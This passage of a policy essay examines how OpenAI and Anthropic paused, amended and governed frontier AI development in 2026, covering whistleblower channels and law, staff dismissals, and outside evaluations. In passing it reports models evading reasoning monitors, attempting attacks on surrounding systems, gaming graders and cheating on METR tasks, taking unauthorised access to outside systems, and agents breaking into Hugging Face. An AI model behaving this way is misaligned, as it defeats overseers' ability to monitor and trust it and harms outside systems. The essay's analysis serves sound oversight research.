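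Fortune (2026) says the framework commits OpenAI to pause development at the Critical level while it works out further safeguards. OpenAI did roughly that, though a little early, because on 7 August it could not rule out the Critical level but had not confirmed it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the framework required the slowdown.

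OpenAI had never written down what safeguards a Critical model needs. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was therefore improvising. Some improvisation was unavoidable, because nobody in April 2025 could have known how Astra would behave. The more serious problem is that OpenAI set the conditions for restarting its large run while the run was paused and the delay was costing it money, which gave it a strong reason to choose conditions it could meet soon.

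It is also unclear who applied those conditions. On 26 August, OpenAI was still working on clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Two days later, OpenAI reported the large run's restart, writing only that "we" had restarted it.

OpenAI gave much more detail about the evidence for releasing Astra. It built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for Sol.

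OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI points out that these findings came mostly from tests where it had asked the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects restrictions better overall. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI had added during the pause, and it works less well on a model that can hide its reasoning. Good behaviour in tests is also harder to confirm in such a model.

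OpenAI's explanations of the delay don't quite match. In August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September a spokesperson said Astra was late partly "because everything was paused after Hugging Face". The two-week pause clearly followed the break-in, while the restrictions of 7 August seem more likely to have come from the framework. Astra is therefore only modest evidence that a written threshold can stop a company, because the break-in had just given OpenAI a very public reason to be careful when it applied the threshold.

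### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic used to have a rule, introduced in its 2023 policy, that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards for that model's capabilities. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company had to introduce a stricter set of protections or pause until it could. It activated one stricter set in May 2025 but left the sets for later levels largely undefined.

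In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations if others don't. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments", and publicly grades its own progress on them. The same rewrite introduced the Risk Reports.

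Anthropic gave several reasons besides the fear of falling behind less careful developers. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". On competition, Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as saying that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

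Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining the later levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit, and dropping a promise openly seems better than making it meaningless without saying so.

#### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the new policy contains three narrower commitments. Two apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

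| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
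| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These commitments do not cover what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lasting lead will be hard to find. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If five competitors each independently had an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that each had done so. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves the decision to its executives.

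In its Charter, OpenAI made an older pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before it does. Together with Anthropic's promise to slow down when it leads, this would in theory let the front-runner take its time. In practice, OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was close to success and deserved its help, and companies rarely judge their main competitors so favorably. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how the company now regards the pledge, and calls on OpenAI to explain how it has prepared to keep it.

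#### How much an amendable promise binds

Critics argue that a promise does little to bind a developer that can amend it. They say a promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the developer back, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that keeping it would do so. Anthropic replies that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful developers set the pace, an argument it also uses for marginal risk. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

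Anthropic credits the old promise with pushing staff to build better filters against biological and chemical weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. But Anthropic found those filters feasible and reasonably cheap. The promise apparently never conflicted with something the company badly wanted to do, so we don't know whether it would have held if it had.

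The public goals that replaced it are weaker still, though easy to check. Anthropic removed one goal from its roadmap because the company had completed it. On 19 October 2026, less than three weeks after the target date, it retired another, which concerned upholding the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. A company may retire a goal because it has met it, found a better one or given up, so readers have to check the explanation each time.

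### Who can rewrite the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees can object but can't block a change, although they choose most of the directors who vote on it. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes.

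After the February rewrite, Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Some amendments made it stricter, such as the one that let the trust request outside reviews, while others loosened it. For example, Anthropic used to share the full Risk Report with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now has to share the full report with only at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

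Changes to definitions may be the most consequential amendments. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI does not count as having dramatically sped up AI progress if the overall pace stays constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company argues that the existing trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. This may well be sensible, but the definition helps determine when Anthropic must delay a model or get an outside review, so editing it can postpone both requirements without changing the rules that impose them.

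At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the recommendation then goes through the same process as one about a release. The chief executive can therefore approve changes to the rules that govern his own launches, though the board can reverse his decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. *Not For Private Gain* criticises the company for leaving it unchanged for 17 months, though a review that led to no changes would have kept the promise.

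Both companies need a way to amend their rules, because a threshold written for the models of 2023 may make little sense for those of 2026. If weaker rules took effect only after a waiting period of, say, 90 days, executives would be much less tempted to relax a rule for a model they were about to launch, and staff, trustees and outsiders would have time to object. Stricter rules could still take effect immediately.

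### Anthropic's pauses without a rule

Anthropic occasionally paused work before it dropped the promise, and it has continued to do so since. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February, staff noticed that a model in training was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks properly. They threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks it trains models on) for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, and each of those had to pass a new review before returning to training.

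In the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

After Anthropic discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, it paused outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and kept its riskier training environments switched off for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

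Amodei announced the largest pause, in which Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from training and running models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

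These pauses weaken the claim that Anthropic would stop caring about safety once it had no rule to obey, but they don't answer the critics' main objection, because Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long. Gizmodo accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "paying lip service" to enforceable rules while continuing development. The accusation seems unfair to Anthropic, which has held up its next model for six weeks, but Gizmodo published it before Anthropic announced the delay.

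Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. But he wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic once imposed a similar rule on itself, and its main objection was to following it alone, so his position is consistent. A law of this kind would also prevent companies from amending the rule themselves.

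### What each kind of pause costs

When a rule requires a pause, cautious staff don't have to win an argument for one just before a launch. The rule will sometimes hold up a harmless model, and if tests can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, a company that stops whenever it is unsure will stop often. The best sign that such a rule works would be for a company to stop when its executives would rather continue, then resume on conditions it wrote before the pause. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra under its threshold rule, but it wrote the conditions for resuming during the pause.

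A discretionary pause lets a company act on worries that nobody has turned into a threshold. But if Anthropic's nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. Outsiders also can't predict when the company will pause, or easily distinguish caution from a project that was running late anyway. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei has said that he could extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Outsiders could judge that decision more easily if the company published in advance what would satisfy it, much as it gave its engineers exit criteria in the spring. The faults a company finds and fixes during a pause are also good evidence for judging it, and the April freeze turned up many.

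After an incident, hardly anyone disputes the need to stop, but by then the harm has been done. OpenAI lost two weeks of training and released Astra some weeks late. It also deactivated the unreleased model most responsible for the break-in. Its new monitoring continues to require extra computing power, equal to roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models. Companies may also concentrate on the last failure and miss the next. Anthropic spent the spring strengthening its own systems but says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, where its July incidents occurred.

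The time between the first warning and the stop is probably the most useful measure of whether a company has learned from an incident. At OpenAI it was more than seven weeks, from late May to 19 July, which the 30-minute rule is meant to prevent. A log of early stops and near misses would be good evidence that the rule works, and stronger evidence than a year without reported incidents, which could also mean that the monitors were not switched on.

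## How staff raise disagreement and what happens to it

In the hypothetical release, the tester who thought the power-grid test was too easy filed a formal concern and received a polite reply. A real tester has several other ways to object, which differ in who hears the objection and whether it arrives before the launch.

| Route | Who receives it | Does anyone owe a reply? | Do the people deciding on the model see it? |
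|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a draft assessment | The colleagues writing it | No | At Anthropic yes, before they approve a Risk Report. OpenAI doesn't promise this |
| Formal report, named or anonymous | A designated executive or a hotline | Yes, at large developers under Californian law | Officers and directors do at least quarterly, which may be after the launch |
| Appeal to the board | Directors | No | The directors do, if they read it in time |
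| Report to a regulator | For example, California's attorney general or an EU authority | In the EU, normally within three months | Only if the regulator contacts the company |
| Public statement | Everyone | No | Yes, but often after the decision |
| Resignation | The employee's manager | No | They learn of the departure, though not always the reason |

### Reports inside the company

Through Anthropic's noncompliance process, staff who think the company is breaking its own safety policy can report it by name or anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any violations it confirms, keep a record and protect the person who reported from retaliation.

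The board receives a quarterly update on all these complaints, including those the investigators rejected, so a manager can't hide a complaint by finding it unsubstantiated. The board hears promptly about any confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk. The policy guarantees that complaints about the RSO go to a director, but it doesn't guarantee this for any others, including those about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO.

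The tester's objection wouldn't fit this process well, because using an easy test may not violate anything. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people in the industry who want to raise concerns, points out that Anthropic's published noncompliance policy isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because it leaves other misconduct and lawbreaking to policies that Anthropic had not made public. In its voluntary commitments, Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The tester would probably have to use the forum or comment on the draft Risk Report.

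OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct, with a separate procedure for each. It encourages staff to try ordinary discussion first where possible. The company forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. OpenAI says that since April 2024 it has also run a hotline, the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour. Anonymity is of limited use to a tester if nobody else could have known what the report contains.

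OpenAI also published its whistleblowing policy earlier than Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to a public policy, while Anthropic answered that its own was not public. OpenAI has since revised its policy, and Drew suggests in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the revision could push other companies to follow.

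Company policies seldom give employees rights they could enforce in court. AIWI explains that American technology companies usually employ people "at will", which lets managers dismiss them without giving a reason unless a law forbids it. The group also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Using the approved channel therefore doesn't guarantee protection from retaliation, though the figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator, since most people probably tell their employer first.

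Appealing to the board also carries risks for staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the directors a memo after a security incident, warning that the company needed better protection against espionage. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, relays his account that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him and denied that his security concerns were the reason. Employees who see this happen may well decide to collect evidence in secret, as Sutskever did in 2023.

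### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

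Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send a monthly update to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

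SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors and may exclude engineers who train models but have no responsibility for risk, though either might notice a danger. The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's managers and to covered colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list journalists, outside evaluators or the public. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report a suspected violation of law, so an employee who thinks a legal release is reckless has much less protection.

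The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Staff can also go directly to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

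Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the company and the authorities took no appropriate action in time, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. But the person must be reporting a breach of EU law. The directive takes effect through EU members' national laws, so a researcher in San Francisco might find it hard to rely on.

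### Going public and leaving

OpenAI once made departing staff choose between keeping their equity and being free to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in 2024, chose to give up equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company dropped the requirement after it became public. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

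Current and former employees of AI companies published a letter called "A Right to Warn". According to TechRepublic, they called on companies not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company, regulators and independent organisations, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. Neither was the independent outside recipient that the signatories wanted.

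Anthropic now promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer can't stop the person from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. The promise doesn't cover confidential information, so a former employee can call a model dangerous but may not be free to publish the test result that shows it.

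Resignation gets attention, but it also takes the dissenter out of later decisions. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and then criticised it for underinvesting in his team's work on preventing long-term AI disasters. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the company disbanded the team, though it said it was redistributing the work. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by that August only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up". If the most worried people leave first, later reviews will contain fewer objections even if the models are no safer.

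#### Jacob Coxon and the New York hearing

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His letter drew more than 100 million views within days (The News International, *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*, 2026). American lawmakers called for new rules. Days later, Amodei, Altman and Musk all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). It's hard to know how much of this Coxon caused, since the summer's break-ins had already alarmed people.

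On 5 October he testified voluntarily to the New York City Council. He thought that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. According to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026), he also said that AI wrote most of the companies' code and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. The claims about code are more useful to a regulator because an inspector could check them.

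Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said at the same hearing that he had tried from inside the company to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. He sent the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By Turner's account, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. If so, his objection reached the right person but had no effect, because nothing required the company to wait for the review.

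New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). But SB 53 doesn't list city councils among the recipients of protected disclosures, so a Californian employee who accepted might have to rely on other laws.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

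OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

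On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They worried that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

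The reasons they report hearing, and their answers, differ from person to person.

| Researcher | Reason or issue, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that it was the way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and internal policies were still developing during the investigation |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, later asked the IT department to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
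| Balesni | He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests | He removed sensitive details before sharing material with other companies and checked with his managers |

All three denied leaking information for an article in The Information about models that would be harder to monitor. They also denied a rumour about sharing a board-level memo, and complained that nobody had asked them about it.

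The public still doesn't know which rules OpenAI believes Korbak and colleagues broke, what information was involved or who received it. Their work may have followed the norms of the time, as they say, and OpenAI may still have found a serious breach that it can't describe without revealing the secret. Remaining employees can't tell either, and unless the company explains what is allowed, cautious ones will avoid outside evaluators altogether, as the three warned.

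SB 53 may not help the three dismissed staff much. Their jobs plausibly made them covered employees, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to an outside evaluator. They would have a stronger case if they had raised the same danger with a manager or the attorney general and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. No published rule requires the three bodies that received the letter to answer it, and the Safety and Security Committee's known powers cover models and safety measures, not personnel.

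### What staff told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described an internal debate at the two companies in November. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff also disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety.

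OpenAI and Anthropic did not dispute in their replies that the debate is happening. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The sources had good reason to stay unnamed a few weeks after the dismissals at OpenAI. But readers can't tell how many of them had seen the models' test results, or how many of their colleagues disagree with them. Among thousands of staff, two dozen people could represent a widespread view or a small, worried minority. An anonymous internal vote with reasons attached would answer these questions much better than a newspaper report can, and the directors could see the results without anyone disclosing a secret. At OpenAI, 394 staff have already signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier,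 which shows that they will object under their own names when enough others do.

### When people speak up

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one important concern that they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. The most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as a troublemaker. Many also thought speaking up would achieve nothing. The study was small and relied on people's memories, but it suggests that a ban on retaliation deals with only part of the problem, since colleagues can think less of someone without breaking any rule.

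Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of those brought to light by an identified person or organization. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, they exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The study excludes frauds that nobody exposed, but the difference between industries suggests that rewards, which SB 53 does not offer, persuade some people to accept the risk.

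A company can have safety problems even if its hotline receives few reports. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to the internal systems of more than 1,000 American companies, using data from NAVEX, the firm that also runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements over the next three years. This is a correlation, and the explanation may be that well-run companies encourage reports. Still, a board whose quarterly update contains no reports should probably ask whether staff trust the channel. AIWI has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies.

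#### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed joints in its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA of this risk in a teleconference. The company recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder.

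NASA managers attacked the recommendation, and Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching, and nobody on the line objected when NASA asked for other views.

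The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching or that its engineers were still opposed. The engineers had objected clearly and in time to people who could have delayed the launch, but their objection didn't reach those officials because the company, though divided, signed a recommendation to proceed. OpenAI's advisory group doesn't have to record a split, so it could likewise turn divided opinion among testers into a single recommendation.

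The comparison has limits. Thiokol's engineers were worried about one part and had some flight data on it, though their charts left out most of the flights without O-ring damage, and including those would have made the pattern clearer. AI testers often have a vaguer worry and no comparable record of accidents. A manager will therefore find it harder to judge whether their objection is right, but can pass it on just as easily.

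### Confidentiality and settled decisions

Companies have good reasons to limit open dissent. A test report may include ways to get past a safeguard or steal a model's weights. Staff will also be less candid in drafts if they expect their doubts to appear in a newspaper. And a team that reopens a decision whenever someone is unhappy with it will get little done, including on safety. OpenAI's remark that it needs "a high degree of trust" is reasonable up to a point.

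Trust is a weaker argument when the company alone decides what counts as sensitive. Managers who want to launch can classify an embarrassing test result as confidential, which makes an employee who discloses it look like the wrongdoer. It therefore helps to have independent directors, trustees, regulators or others who can hear secrets without publishing them. If they reliably read and answered objections, companies would have a much stronger case for punishing leaks. When they don't, the press is often the only recipient left that managers can't control.

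Under a reasonable compromise, staff could take the evidence to any of these recipients at any time, but a settled decision would be reopened only for new information or an argument the deciders hadn't answered. Public criticism without secret details should stay allowed in any case, since it reveals nothing an attacker could use.

### What a recorded minority opinion would add

A company could also report dissent along with the decision. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers decide by majority, and one in ten of the models they review is unsafe. If the board hears only that the reviewers recommend release, the chance that the model is unsafe is 1.2%. If it also learns that the vote was unanimous, the chance falls to 0.12%. If it learns that one reviewer objected, the chance rises to 4.2%, about 35 times as high as after a unanimous vote.

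Only about a quarter of the releases would draw an objection, but those would include 92% of the unsafe ones. Directors with little time could catch most mistakes by rechecking the split votes. But if the reviewers share one judgement half the time, only about a third of the unsafe releases would draw an objection, because the reviewers would more often make the same mistake.

The record would also help other doubters, since a tester who sees a colleague's objection in the file may be more willing to add her own. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of several lines matched another in length, while the rest of the group, who were working for Asch, agreed on a wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about 37% of these trials, but only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer.

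NASA's current rules are one example of how to record disagreement. A person who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and their recommendations, and the document goes to the next level of management. An AI company could also ask the dissenter to state which test result would change their mind, and require the decision-maker to answer in writing before launch. The company could withhold the dissenter's name from the board but share it with whoever checks the facts.

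Companies have a reason to resist written objections, which can become evidence against them in court if the model later causes harm. Some reviewers might also object to everything to protect themselves, and the board would learn nothing from their objections. A company could discourage this by tracking how each reviewer's objections turn out, although it will seldom learn whether a model it held back was safe.

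## What research teams publish and what they show outside reviewers

A tester who can't persuade her managers may want to publish what she found, or at least show it to someone outside the company. Her colleagues usually have a say before she publishes, because publication can't be undone.

### Who decides on a paper

Authors normally propose a paper for publication. Scientific journals generally expect every author to approve the final manuscript, so a researcher who considers a result dangerous can keep their name off it. The others may still be able to remove that person's contribution and publish the rest. In a company, managers and lawyers also review the paper, and they can block it because the company owns the work.

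Managers sometimes hold papers back for reasons other than safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months to protect its competitive position, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished paper was dangerous, useful to competitors or just embarrassing.

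A team can also publish a finding without everything needed to repeat it. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI protein-design tools could disguise known toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed them. Before publishing, they warned suppliers and helped write a patch, which caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. They gave the riskiest data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit that decides who may see them. This approach seems better than publishing everything or nothing, but it took about two years and depended on a small group of suppliers being able to fix the problem.

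Many security researchers give a software company a deadline, often 90 days, before they publish a flaw in its product. OpenAI doesn't commit to a strict timeline for publishing flaws it finds in other people's software. It may publish, for example, with the vendor's permission or if there is credible evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw. The lack of a strict deadline reduces the risk of publishing before a fix is ready, but it gives a slow vendor less reason to hurry.

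### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. The full model had 1.5 billion. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse. Also in August, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

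OpenAI had nine months to study GPT-2 during its staged release, but it controlled access to models that capable for only about six. As in the unilateralist's curse, the people most willing to publish decided for everyone. The lack of misuse is little evidence of whether the delay helped, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm even without the delay.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, decided to keep most new results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI worried that its ideas might speed up dangerous AI, and it wanted researchers to think freely without constantly asking whether they could publish. At the end of 2020, MIRI said that it was changing direction and that this research had progressed more slowly than it had hoped. By 2024, it had made policy and public communication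 its priority. Secrecy meant that few outsiders could point out mistakes, though it may not have caused the slow progress.

In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to test whether an attacker could raise it to OpenAI's High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Few outside groups could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' advice changed the final fine-tuning process, and the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

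Asking for criticism before an irreversible step is sensible, and a record of rejected advice lets readers judge the company's reasons. But METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary on 23 October, 11 weeks after the release. By then, criticism from readers could no longer affect the release.

### What reviewers may say

OpenAI's contracts from that period required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The company says it checks assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

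METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR didn't change any conclusions after the company's review. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

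Complete freedom to publish wouldn't have made the main result any clearer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
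| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

METR ran a pilot with several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No participant had the right to approve the final report, but any company could leave without METR announcing it, as long as it hadn't yet approved the use of its non-public information. A company that expected an unflattering result could therefore have dropped out, and readers would have seen only the companies that stayed.

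### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders examine much more. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on its premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged.

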